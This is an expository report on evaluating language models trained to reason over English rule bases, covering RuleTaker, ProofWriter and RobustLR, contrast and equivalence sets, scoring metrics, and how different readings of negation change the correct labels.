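# Testing trained rule reasoners with small logical edits: contrast sets, equivalence rewrites and what they reveal

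## Rule bases in English and the models trained to reason over them

In natural-language rule reasoning, a language model reads a short set of facts and if-then rules, written in English, and judges whether another sentence follows from them. The sentences usually describe invented people or animals, so the model must rely on logic, with little help from general knowledge. Since 2020, researchers have generated hundreds of thousands of these problems and trained models that answer nearly all of them correctly. From 2022 on, several groups tested these models by making a small logical change to a problem, such as adding an "and" or a "not" or reversing a rule, and checking whether the model's answer changes exactly when it should.

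### The task and its vocabulary

A very small example comes from Sanyal, Liao and Ren's *ROBUSTLR* (2022), a test suite built from edits of this kind:

- Fact: Charlie is tall.
- Rule: Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall.
- Statement: Erin is kind.

The fact and the rule together form the theory, or rule base. A fact is an unconditional statement. A rule has a condition ("Charlie is tall") and a conclusion ("Erin is kind"), and in English either can come first. In logical notation, the fact is tall(Charlie) and the rule is tall(Charlie) → kind(Erin).

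The model must judge the statement from the theory alone, answering True if the statement follows from the theory, False if its negation follows, and Unknown if neither does. Here "Erin is kind" is True and "Erin is not kind" is False. "Erin is tall" is Unknown because the theory contains nothing about Erin's height. The facts and rules needed to derive a statement make up its proof set, which here is the whole theory. Adding the fact "Gary is smart" would not change the answer, and the new sentence would lie outside the proof set. Sanyal and colleagues call such a sentence a distractor, and realistic test problems contain many of them.

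Forward chaining is the standard mechanical way to find the answer. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions are already met, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing. Let F₀ be the set of given facts. Then Fₖ₊₁ is Fₖ together with the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all lie in Fₖ, and the procedure stops when Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ. With finitely many names and properties, it must stop.

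To show this with a longer example, suppose the theory also contains a second rule, "Gary is round, if Erin is kind", and the statement is "Gary is not round".

1. F₀ contains only "Charlie is tall".
2. The condition of the rule about Erin is in F₀, so F₁ adds "Erin is kind".
3. The condition of the rule about Gary is now in F₁, so F₂ adds "Gary is round".
4. No rule yields anything further, so F₃ = F₂ and the procedure ends.

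The statement negates a derived fact, so the answer is False. Deriving that fact took two rounds of rule application, so the problem has depth 2. A statement given as a fact in the theory has depth 0.

Rules in the larger datasets are often general. For example, "If someone is young and round then they are kind" covers every person named in the theory, and its "and" means the rule applies only to people with both properties.

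### Generating the problems

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) set the pattern that most later work follows. Older reasoning systems needed their knowledge in a formal language, and translating English into one had proved hard. Clark and his colleagues asked whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could learn to reason directly over English sentences. Their dataset and models are called RuleTaker.

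A program writes and labels the main RuleTaker problems. It first draws a random theory in logical form, with 1 to 16 facts and at most nine rules. Half of the theories contain negation. A rule may have more than one condition, joined by "and", but it never contains "or", so a high score on RuleTaker is no evidence that a model can reason with "or".

The program then runs forward chaining to completion and records everything the theory implies. It discards inconsistent theories and those whose longest derivation falls short of the target depth. From the rest it picks statements at each depth, some derivable and some not, and negates enough of them to balance the True and False answers. A theory in the set of depth d yields up to 4(d + 1) questions. Finally, simple templates turn the logic into English, for instance "If [condition] and [condition] then [conclusion]" or "All rough people are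 green".

The label comes from the logical form, so it does not depend on how anyone reads the English. For example, the Allen Institute for AI's *ruletaker*, a later rewrite of the generator, stores each theory as logic, as English and as a program for ProbLog, an automatic solver that computes the label. In its sample output, the lion likes the cow, whoever likes the cow is cold, and whoever is cold is nice. The solver therefore marks "Lion is nice" as true, at depth 2. Only these three of the theory's thirteen facts and rules matter to the answer. The same solver can relabel a theory after someone edits it, so large-scale edit tests take little effort.

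RuleTaker has only two labels, True and False, because Clark and colleagues made the closed-world assumption, under which anything the theory does not imply counts as false. For example, "Erin is tall" is labeled False if the theory does not imply it.

They produced five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. They split each dataset into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, and no theory appears in more than one part. The test is in-distribution because the test problems, though new to the model, come from the same generator and share the templates and construction patterns of the training problems.

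### Training a classifier or a text generator

Most of the early work uses two models from 2019. Much stronger systems have since replaced both in general use, so results on them are evidence about models of that period.

RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) first learns by guessing hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. Clark and colleagues started from a RoBERTa already fine-tuned on RACE, a collection of nearly 100,000 questions from English examinations in China. They gave it the theory and the statement as one sequence, with a marker at the start and separators after each part. The network computes a vector for every position, and a final layer turns the vector at the opening marker into a single number. The answer is True if that number is above zero and False otherwise. Training adjusts the weights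 to raise the probability of the correct label. For problems with three labels, Sanyal and colleagues replaced the single number with a three-way choice.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) present T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. The model handles every language task by taking text as input and producing text as output, so it classifies an input by writing the label word. For rule reasoning, the input contains the statement and the theory, and the model learns to write "True", "False" or "Unknown".

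Training on answers alone doesn't show either model how to reach them, so any procedure that produces the right labels scores as well in training as forward chaining.

### RuleTaker's scores

The RuleTaker models did extremely well on their own test sets, where random guessing would score 50%. Clark and colleagues also tested every model on questions from the deepest dataset, and those results were less uniform.

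| Maximum depth in training | Own test set (%) | Depth-3 questions (%) | Depth-5 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 23.1 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

The model trained to depth 3 generalized well, correctly answering 97.6% of depth-5 questions without having trained on any. The model trained at depth 0 is more instructive here. It scored 100% on its own test set but far below chance on deeper questions. Clark and colleagues explain that it had learned to call every fact false unless the theory stated it outright. This policy is always correct at depth 0 but involves no reasoning, and the model's in-distribution score did not reveal the flaw.

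Other checks suggest that the task is not trivial and that the models rely on what they learned before fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues ran a simple word-matching network as a sanity check, and it reached only 64.1% on the deepest dataset. When they systematically replaced every word in the depth-3 data with a random one, so that the sentences had no grammar, RoBERTa's score after training fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. They also tested the models on theories that crowdworkers had paraphrased and on a few rule bases written by hand.

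On one of the hand-written sets, about electrical circuits, the model trained on the deepest data scored 76.7%, while the model trained only to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Almost all the failures at higher depths involved a statement that matched the conclusion of a rule whose conditions did not hold, and the right answer was False. Clark and colleagues traced the errors to a form of rule that their generator seldom produced, and called the result a blind spot.

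### Removing one sentence at a time

The RuleTaker paper already contains a simple edit test. Clark and colleagues took the 5,904 questions in the deepest test set whose answer was True and whose theories had no negation. For each question, they deleted one sentence of the theory at a time and asked the question again. They called a sentence critical if every proof of the statement in question uses it. Deleting a critical sentence should change the answer to False, and deleting any other sentence should leave it True. In the small theory, "Charlie is tall" is critical because "Erin is kind" can't be proved without it.

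The procedure produced 113,978 edited problems. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its correct answer over 99% of the time. When the sentence was critical, the model correctly flipped its answer in 81% of the cases it had originally got right (16,654 of 20,549). In the other 3,895, it still answered True although the statement no longer had support. Clark and colleagues note that a theorem prover would flip its answer every time, and they judge the model moderately robust.

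Accuracy over all the edited problems was 96.3%, which the paper describes as largely unchanged from the original 99.4%. That average mostly reflects easy cases, because about 82% of the deletions removed an irrelevant sentence (calculated here from the paper's counts). The 81% is more informative about whether the model follows the logic. The errors behind that figure also resemble the circuit errors, since in both the model accepted a conclusion whose necessary support had been removed or was never there.

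Clark, Tafjord and Richardson present a more favourable case on the project's web page. Given rules that make iron a metal and metals conductors, the model answers that nails conduct electricity. If one rule is changed so that iron is an insulator, the model correctly judges the same statement false. This example shows that the model can respond to an edit, but measuring how reliably it does so requires testing many edits.

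### ProofWriter and the Unknown label

In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) rebuilt the RuleTaker data and added a version with an open-world assumption, in which a statement is Unknown if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. They also repaired flaws in the original theories. A few of those theories had rules that depended on one another's negations in a circle, so more than one set of answers was defensible.

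Their model, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, writes a proof along with the answer. One variant generates both in a single pass. The other is trained to generate one inference at a time, and a loop adds each new conclusion to the theory and calls the model again until it finds nothing more. Together, the model and the loop carry out forward chaining. Both variants gave the right answer on 99.6% to 99.7% of the test questions, with or without the Unknown label, and their proofs were correct 95.4% to 98.0% of the time.

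### Two readings of a near-perfect score

Clark and colleagues left open whether the transformer was "actually 'reasoning'", and said only that it reproduced the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner. Others still draw the stronger conclusion that such models reason. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) trains a new recursive architecture on 5,000 RuleTaker problems and presents its 97.6% accuracy on 3,000 others as proof that it can reason on logical data without writing out intermediate steps.

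Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, give good reason to be cautious about that inference. They tested BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, on simple rule problems without negation. They first set the weights of a BERT by hand so that one layer parsed the text and each later layer carried out one round of forward chaining. This network solved every problem up to depth 10, which shows that the architecture can carry out forward chaining. They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on problems from one generator, and it scored 95.5% on depth-6 problems from that generator. A second generator covered exactly the same space of problems but fixed the answers first and then chose rules to fit. The same trained model scored 57.3% on depth-6 problems from this second generator.

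The two sets differed only in their statistics, not in their logic. One such statistic is the number of rules. Theories with more rules tend to prove more, and in Zhang and colleagues' data most statements were true once a theory had over 40 rules. A model can therefore use the number of rules to help predict the answer without reading any of them.

Sanyal and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in 2022. Their RoBERTa and T5 models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on held-out problems that included "or", which RuleTaker's problems did not, but the researchers thought it unlikely that the models had understood the task perfectly. Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, also asked whether such systems had learned the intended reasoning or relied on shallow shortcuts.

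A model that answers True for the theory about Charlie and Erin may have applied the rule, or it may only have matched the statement to the words "Erin is kind" in the rule. If the rule required Charlie to be tall *and round*, the words would match just as well, but the correct answer would be Unknown. Researchers built their edited theories to distinguish models that apply the rules from models that match words, and so to find out whether a score near 100% means that a model has learned what "and", "or", "not" and "if" mean.

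## Contrast sets, equivalence sets and how they are scored

An edit test turns one problem with a known answer into a small set of close variants, each with a known answer. The two main kinds are contrast sets and equivalence sets. Researchers score them in several ways, so similar scores can mean quite different things.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets to remedy systematic gaps in language datasets. For example, in one widely used collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the first sentence entails the second, so a model can use these words to guess the label. A random split leaves the same gap in the training and test data, so the test score does not expose the shortcut. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the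 number of rules in a theory was the same kind of shortcut.

The definition starts from a test input x, the pivot. Let d be a measure of distance between inputs and ε a small threshold. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all nearby inputs x′, each paired with its correct label y′:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this set, and the sampled inputs typically have a different label from the pivot. A model has contrast consistency on C(x) if it labels every input in C(x) correctly.

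Gardner and colleagues left both the distance and the sampling to expert judgment. Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, edited test items from ten existing datasets by hand. In a dataset about the order of events, for example, changing "once" to "before" can reverse which of two events came first. The researchers edited without looking at a model's answers, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes each, so a thousand would take about 17 to 50 hours.

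They then tested models that were at or near the state of the art in 2020, trained only on the original data. Scores fell on all ten datasets, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Five of the results were:

| Dataset and task | Original items (%) | Edited items (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM, stance of an argument | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb, tone of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
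| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The consistency column counts the original item as part of each set. The edits do not seem to have made the items much harder for people. On the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested themselves, they scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

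They also advised against generating such edits automatically, because a program that can edit an example so that its correct label changes usually has to be able to do the task already. Rule reasoning is an exception, because a solver can relabel the edited theories.

A contrast set can only give evidence against a model. A model that fails has answers that depart from the correct ones near the pivot, but passing doesn't show that a model is correct everywhere nearby, since no one can label every possible neighbor.

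### Equivalence sets and the opposite ability

An equivalence set changes the form of a problem but not what follows from it, so the right answer stays the same. Sanyal and colleagues built both contrast sets and equivalence sets for RobustLR. In the theory about Charlie and Erin, requiring Charlie to be round as well as tall changes the answer for the statement "Erin is kind". Rewriting the original rule as its contrapositive, "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall", leaves the answer True, at least in classical logic.

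Some edits in a contrast set leave the answer unchanged. RobustLR's contrast sets also include "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall or round", for which the answer is still True. Gardner and colleagues allow for this by defining the edits as ones that "typically" change the answer.

The two kinds of set reward opposite behavior. A model that repeats its first answer after every edit passes every equivalence set whose base problem it got right, but it fails every contrast set in which the answer changes. A model that changes its answer whenever the text changes can pass those contrast sets, but it fails the equivalence sets.

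Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this conflict in image recognition, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes after a small edit that preserves the true label, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true label changes. They found that training against the first fault can worsen the second. One classifier of handwritten digits was proven to keep the original image's correct label for 87% of test images, whatever changes were made within a fixed distance. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images by hand within that distance, aiming to turn one digit into another. The classifier agreed with human readers on only 12% of the altered images, because it had become stable over a region that included other digits.

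In text, too, a model can pass edits that change the answer but fail edits that keep it. In *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) give the example of "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away", where "almost" means there was no goal, and "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away", where the goal still counts. They added 500 edited and 500 unedited match reports to the training data of a RoBERTa model. Where the model answered the unedited report correctly, it then also answered correctly for 94% of the edits that cancelled a goal. When "almost" was moved to a position where it didn't cancel the goal, the model solved 0.03% of the problems. It had learned to ignore any sentence containing a word like "almost", and only the edits that kept the answer revealed this.

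### Adversarial examples, augmented training data and fresh samples

Adversarial examples are inputs constructed to make a model fail. The attacker usually looks for a change that keeps the correct label but alters the model's answer, which is why Gardner and colleagues call the method almost the opposite of theirs. An equivalence set also keeps the label, but its edits are fixed in advance, regardless of the model's answers. This difference affects how the scores should be read because, as Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, anyone could build a test for an imperfect model entirely out of its own errors. The failure rate on such a test would be 100%, but it would not show how common the errors are. Bowman and Dahl oppose replacing standard benchmarks with adversarial ones for this kind of reason, though they accept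 that expert-written examples help diagnose particular faults.

Counterfactually augmented data uses similar edits for training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, with no unnecessary changes. A recurrent network, an older type than the transformer, scored 79.3% on original reviews but 55.7% on revised ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. These later scores don't show how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of edits, because its training included revised reviews. The benefit also depends on what the editors change, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) notes that their edits may touch only a few of the features that matter.

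Repeating the original collection procedure gives a fresh random sample of test items. Such a sample can show whether researchers have tuned their models to one particular test set, but it has the same gaps as the original procedure. RuleTaker's held-out test is a sample of this kind, so it did not reveal the depth-0 model's shortcut.

### Accuracy and consistency

Suppose a test has M families, and let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers version j of family i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

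- Accuracy = (sum of all cᵢⱼ) / (total number of versions)
- Consistency = (number of families in which every cᵢⱼ is 1) / M

Gu and Chen (2026) use the second measure in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Each of their 350 families has a base question and four reformulations. Most reformulations keep the answer, but one type reverses it, so a model can't pass by giving the same answer every time.

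Consistency is lower than accuracy even when the edited versions are no harder than the original. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of five versions correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all five right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This calculation is not from the papers.

Real errors are rarely independent, so for a given accuracy, consistency shows how widely the errors are spread across families. At 95% accuracy, consistency could be as high as 95% if all the errors fell in the same few families, or as low as 75% if no two errors shared a family.

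Some gaps are larger than compounding would produce. Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4-mini, without its reasoning mode, answered 98.9% of base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of families. If its errors had been independent and as rare as on the base questions, it would have been consistent on about 95% of families (again calculated here), so most of the gap must come from reformulations that were harder for the model than the base question.

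Consistency also depends on the size of the family. Under the same assumptions, 95% accuracy gives 81% consistency over four versions and 70% over seven. RobustLR's families have four versions for "not" and seven for "and", so a lower consistency on "and" would not in itself show that "and" is harder.

### Flip rate

Accuracy before and after an edit can hide changes in individual answers. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) therefore measure a flip rate in *Beyond Surface Forms*. Of N edited problems, let a be the number that go from right to wrong and b the number that go from wrong to right. Then:

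- Flip rate = (a + b) / N
- Change in accuracy = (b − a) / N

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. After an edit, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong but 10 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its flip rate is 20%. Thatikonda and colleagues found that the accuracy of current open models often stayed nearly level while many individual answers switched between right and wrong.

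This version of the flip rate counts changes in correctness, while others count changes in the predicted label. The two can give opposite results on a contrast set. If the right answer changes from True to Unknown and the model predicts both correctly, its label has changed but its correctness has not. A high rate of label changes may therefore be right on a contrast set, though it is a fault on an equivalence set, where the right answer stays the same.

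For edits that change the correct answer, Thatikonda and colleagues also report how often the model still gives the original answer. This retention rate distinguishes a model that is insensitive to the edit from one that responds to it but reasons incorrectly.

### RobustLR's weighted F1

Sanyal and colleagues use a less familiar score. For each base theory, they pool the model's answers on that theory and all its edited versions. Within the pool, they compute an F1 score for each label k:

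F1ₖ = 2TPₖ / (2TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ)

Here TPₖ is the number of versions correctly labeled k, FPₖ the number wrongly labeled k, and FNₖ the number whose correct label is k but which received another. If nₖ of the n versions have the correct label k, the theory's score is the weighted sum:

Weighted F1 = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × F1ₖ

The reported figure is the average over all theories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the four versions in a family for "not" have the correct answers True, False, Unknown and Unknown. A model that ignores the edits and always answers True has one true positive and three false positives for that label, so its F1 for True is 2/5, or 0.40. Its F1 for the other two labels is 0. Since one of the four correct answers is True, that label has a weight of one quarter, and the weighted F1 is 0.10. The model's accuracy is 25% and its consistency is zero.

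The score also depends on which mistake the model makes. If it gets three versions right but answers True where the answer is False, it scores 0.67. If it answers True for one of the Unknown versions, it scores 0.75. (These examples were calculated for this report from the formula.) A RobustLR score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the answers were right. The score also tends to overstate performance on the edits because the pool includes the unedited theory, which the models usually get right. This especially affects contrapositives, where the family has only two versions.

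### Edits outside the training distribution

The main objection to all these tests is that an edited problem may be unlike anything in the training data. The model might then fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if it has learned the relevant logic for the usual inputs. RuleTaker's blind spot on the circuit problems makes this a serious possibility.

One response is to measure unfamiliarity separately. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) do this in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, where they tested reading models on computer-generated football reports. Each test item has three versions. The base report describes a goal, the edited report cancels it with a phrase such as "almost", and a control report leaves the sentence out altogether. The edited and control reports have the same correct answer. If B, E and C are the sets of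 items that a model gets right in the base, edited and control versions, the score is:

DICE = |B ∩ E ∩ C| / |B ∩ C|

This conditional score counts only items where the model has already handled the unfamiliar reports correctly. Even so, the best model of 2020 reached only 40%. In 82% of the failures, the model gave the base answer again. Clark and colleagues' 81% for deleting a critical sentence is a similar conditional score, but it has no control version.

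The later experiments with "almost" and similar expressions support this separation. A RoBERTa model scored 11% on a version of DICE without the control report. It scored 9% after training on 1,000 unedited match reports and 92% after training on 1,000 edited ones. This rules out unfamiliar subject matter as the obstacle, but the original training data may still have lacked examples in which the inserted words affected the answer.

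Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) turn that concern into a condition in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, calling a test fair if the training data are sufficient for the generalization it requires. To teach a model "if p then q" as a function of truth values, for example, the training data must include all four combinations of true and false for p and q. Otherwise several functions fit the data, and the model has no basis for choosing among them. By this standard, it would be unfair to test a RuleTaker model on "or", which never occurs in its rules.

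One of Sanyal and colleagues' training sets contains all three operators and every form of rule that appears in the contrast sets. This only partly meets Geiger and colleagues' condition, because it does not ensure that training shows each operator applied to every combination of facts.

Keeping the edits small also helps isolate the cause of a failure. Gardner and colleagues wanted each edited item to keep the vocabulary, sentence patterns and misleading cues of the original, and to add no new kind of challenge. If a model solves a theory of twenty sentences but fails when two words are added to one of them, the length, names and layout of the theory can't have caused the failure. Gaskell and colleagues likewise cap the edits their attacker may make.

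A cap on the size of an edit can't settle the matter, however, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to how unusual the result is. Adding a single "or" produces a kind of theory that RuleTaker doesn't contain. A small edit can also change the answer. Adding "and round" to one rule changes the answer about Erin, while rewriting every rule in a long theory as its contrapositive leaves the answer unchanged in classical logic. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since one could use that distance to classify any new input by its nearest labeled neighbor. The correct label of an edited theory has to come from a solver, and the solver's answer depends on the logic it applies.

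## Which edits keep the answer, and under which reading of "not"

Datasets of English rules use three readings of "not": classical entailment, negation as failure, and forward chaining over explicit negations. The reading determines which rewrites leave the answer unchanged.

### Three readings of "not"

Classical entailment considers every possible situation in which all the sentences of the theory hold. A statement is True if it holds in all of those situations, False if it holds in none, and Unknown if it holds in some but not others. A solver can find the label by looking for contradictions, a link that Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, use to build harder problems. For a theory T and a statement s:

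- If T and "not s" contradict each other, the answer is True.
- If T and s contradict each other, the answer is False.
- If neither pair is contradictory, the answer is Unknown.

Clark and colleagues chose two closed-world labels for RuleTaker, based on negation as failure, which counts "not p" as true whenever p cannot be derived. In one of their sample theories, the rabbit eats the bald eagle, and anyone who eats the bald eagle but does not eat the rabbit is furry. The theory gives no information on whether the rabbit eats the rabbit, so under negation as failure it does not, and it is furry. Under classical negation, "The rabbit is furry" is Unknown.

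Under this reading, new information can also remove a conclusion. For example, adding the fact "The rabbit eats the rabbit" removes the conclusion that the rabbit is furry. Under the other two readings, an extra sentence can add conclusions but never remove them. With negation as failure, deleting one fact can also make another derivable, which can invalidate a proof that never mentioned the deleted fact. Clark and colleagues avoided this complication in their deletion test by using only theories without negation.

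Forward chaining over explicit negations treats "Erin is not kind" as a fact in its own right. A rule with that condition applies only once the theory states the fact or the procedure derives it. If the procedure derives neither a statement nor its negation, the answer is Unknown.

### One rule turned around

Take the fact "Charlie is tall", the rule "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall", and the statement "Erin is kind". The rule is the contrapositive of "If Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind".

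Classically, there are four possible situations, since Charlie may or may not be tall and Erin may or may not be kind. The fact rules out the two in which Charlie is not tall. The rule excludes the one in which he is tall and Erin is not kind. Erin is kind in the only situation left, so the statement is True.

Under negation as failure, "Erin is kind" cannot be derived, because it is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule, so the answer is False. Erin therefore counts as not kind, and the rule yields "Charlie is not tall", which contradicts the fact. Clark and colleagues' generator discards inconsistent theories, so it would never have produced this one. Tafjord and colleagues banned negated conclusions altogether in their repaired closed-world data, so a rule with a positive condition and a positive conclusion has no permissible contrapositive there.

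Forward chaining over explicit negations starts with F₀, which contains only "Charlie is tall". The rule needs "Erin is not kind", which is not in F₀, so it does not apply and F₁ = F₀. The procedure derives neither "Erin is kind" nor its negation, so the answer is Unknown.

| Reading of "not" | Answer with the original rule | Answer with the contrapositive |
|---|---|---|
| Classical entailment | True | True |
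| Negation as failure | True | False |
| Forward chaining over explicit negations | True | Unknown |

All three readings of "not" give the same answer for the original rule, so a model's answer to the base problem doesn't show which reading it has learned.

Contraposition can also reverse an answer in closed-world data when both versions of the rule are permissible. An illustrative theory from Gaskell and colleagues contains the rule "Anyone who is not happy is smart". Nothing in the theory implies that Sarah is happy, so "Sarah is smart" is True. If the rule is replaced by its contrapositive, "Anyone who is not smart is happy", Sarah counts as not smart and is therefore happy, and "Sarah is smart" becomes False (this reversal was worked out for this report). Classically, each rule means only that everyone is happy or smart or both, so the statement is Unknown before and after. Under negation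 as failure, a rule is used only to derive its conclusion, so contraposing it changes which property the solver derives.

### Contraposition in RobustLR

Sanyal and colleagues define RobustLR's three labels by what can be proved from the theory. They give the label True to one of their examples, the contrapositive about Charlie and Erin. Classical entailment is the only one of the three readings that gives that label, so contraposition preserves the answer in RobustLR but not in RuleTaker's closed-world data.

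The label stays the same even though the steps needed to reach it change. They are wrong to add that the label stays the same because the steps do. With the original rule, one application is enough. Forward chaining never makes suppositions, but with the contrapositive the solver has to suppose that Erin is not kind, derive that Charlie is not tall, notice that this contradicts the fact, and reject the supposition.

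RobustLR replaces every rule in the theory with its contrapositive. If all the facts and rules were originally positive, forward chaining over the rewritten theory would derive nothing beyond the original facts. A model that had learned forward chaining perfectly would answer Unknown wherever the original answer depended on a rule, and RobustLR would count those answers as errors. A low score on contrapositives may therefore mean that a model has learned a different logic from the one in the test.

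RobustLR's other two rewrites keep the answer under all three readings of "not". One merges two rules with the same condition, so "if p then q" and "if p then r" become "if p then q and r". The other merges two rules with the same conclusion, so "if p then q" and "if r then q" become "if p or r then q". The answer stays the same because a merged rule applies exactly when at least one of the original rules would have applied, and it yields the same facts.

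The contrast edits also depend less on how "not" is read. Adding "and round" to the rule about Erin changes the answer to Unknown under classical entailment and forward chaining, and to False under negation as failure, so "Erin is kind" no longer follows under any of the three readings.

### ProofWriter's open-world labels

ProofWriter uses the same three labels as RobustLR but assigns them under a different logic. Tafjord and colleagues take their semantics from Datalog, a database rule language in which a fact is true only if forward chaining derives it. For the open-world version, they replaced negation as failure with what they call "hard negation", which allows negative facts and conclusions, so forward chaining works over explicit negations.

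One of Tafjord and colleagues' sample theories shows the difference from classical logic. It states that the lion is not big and that anything that chases the lion is big. Classically, it follows that the lion does not chase the lion, but this is not among the nine valid implications they list for the theory. The list also omits two other classical consequences, that the mouse does not visit the tiger and that the dog does not. (The three missing consequences were worked out for this report.) A classical prover would label "The lion chases the lion" False, but the correct ProofWriter label is Unknown.

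Researchers who ran classical provers on the open-world data found some labels that did not match the provers' results. Richardson and Sabharwal checked the labels with two kinds of automatic solver and found mismatches in around 1%. They attributed these to apparent errors in converting the closed-world data and used corrected labels in their experiments. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, had a language model translate 600 of the problems into input for the theorem prover Z3. They found six problems labeled Unknown whose answers were provably True or False, and treated these as mistakes in the dataset.

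Some of these labels may be correct under ProofWriter's own logic. Everything that forward chaining derives is also classically valid, so in a consistent theory a classical prover can change some Unknowns to True or False but can never overturn a True or a False. All six of Raza and Milic-Frayling's corrections change Unknowns, which is what a difference in logic would produce. Conversion errors could also have affected True and False labels. Without a breakdown of Richardson and Sabharwal's 1% by label, we cannot tell how much of it each explanation accounts for.

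The two logics agree on about 99% of the unedited problems, so a model could learn either one and still score close to 100% on ProofWriter. Contrapositives are a useful test because the two logics often disagree once rules are rewritten in that form.

Classical logic differs much more from closed-world labels. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, translated 187 questions from their own closed-world benchmark into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean accepted proofs for 104 of the 105 statements labeled True but could refute only 30 of the 82 labeled False. In the problems from which they had deleted an essential rule, it refuted none of the 20 statements labeled False, because deleting a rule makes a conclusion underivable without making it untrue. Likewise, when Clark and colleagues deleted a critical sentence, the right answer became False only because RuleTaker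 assumes a closed world. In an open-world version, it would be Unknown.

### Rules that depend on each other's negations

Negation as failure is itself ambiguous if the theory contains a cycle. Suppose one rule makes Erin kind if Gary is not kind, and another makes Gary kind if Erin is not kind. These rules allow two sets of answers, one in which only Erin is kind and one in which only Gary is.

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, compare four standard ways of handling such cases. For "Erin is kind", these give:

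- Yes, if one consistent set of answers is enough (credulous reasoning).
- No, if the statement must hold in every consistent set (skeptical reasoning).
- Undefined, under the three-valued "well-founded" semantics.
- No answer at all under the procedure used by the programming language Prolog, which goes around the loop forever.

The four agree on any theory without cycles. Clark and colleagues set out to exclude cycles through negation from RuleTaker, so the choice among the four does not affect its labels, apart from those of the few faulty theories that Tafjord and colleagues later repaired. An edit can still create such a cycle, for example by keeping "Anyone who is not happy is smart" and adding its contrapositive as a second rule. The added rule is redundant in classical logic, but under negation as failure it turns a definite answer about Sarah into an ambiguous one.

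Current models can distinguish these readings if the prompt names the one to use. On 120 programs, 90 of which contained a cycle, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed each of the four named readings without an error. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. When the prompt did not name a reading, the two stronger models agreed with each other on all 120 programs, but their shared policy matched none of the four readings. They gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent set of answers existed and all such sets agreed. This policy is sensible, but a benchmark built on one of the four readings without stating it in the prompt would mark some of the answers wrong.

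Some datasets use their own convention for "not". *PrologMCP* (2026) describes a dataset in which "not" refers only to the facts given at the start, so anything derived later is ignored. In one of its problems, the correct answer to "Charlie is smart" is True. OpenAI's o4-mini derived "Charlie is dull" from the other rules and answered False. False is correct under ordinary negation as failure, but the prompt specified the dataset's convention, so the answer counts as an error.

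### Synonyms and recomputed labels

Attacks on language models often replace a word with a synonym and assume that the correct answer stays the same. In a rule base, however, even a one-word change can break a derivation, so that the attacker compares the model's answer with an outdated label. Gaskell and colleagues call this the logical inconsistency problem.

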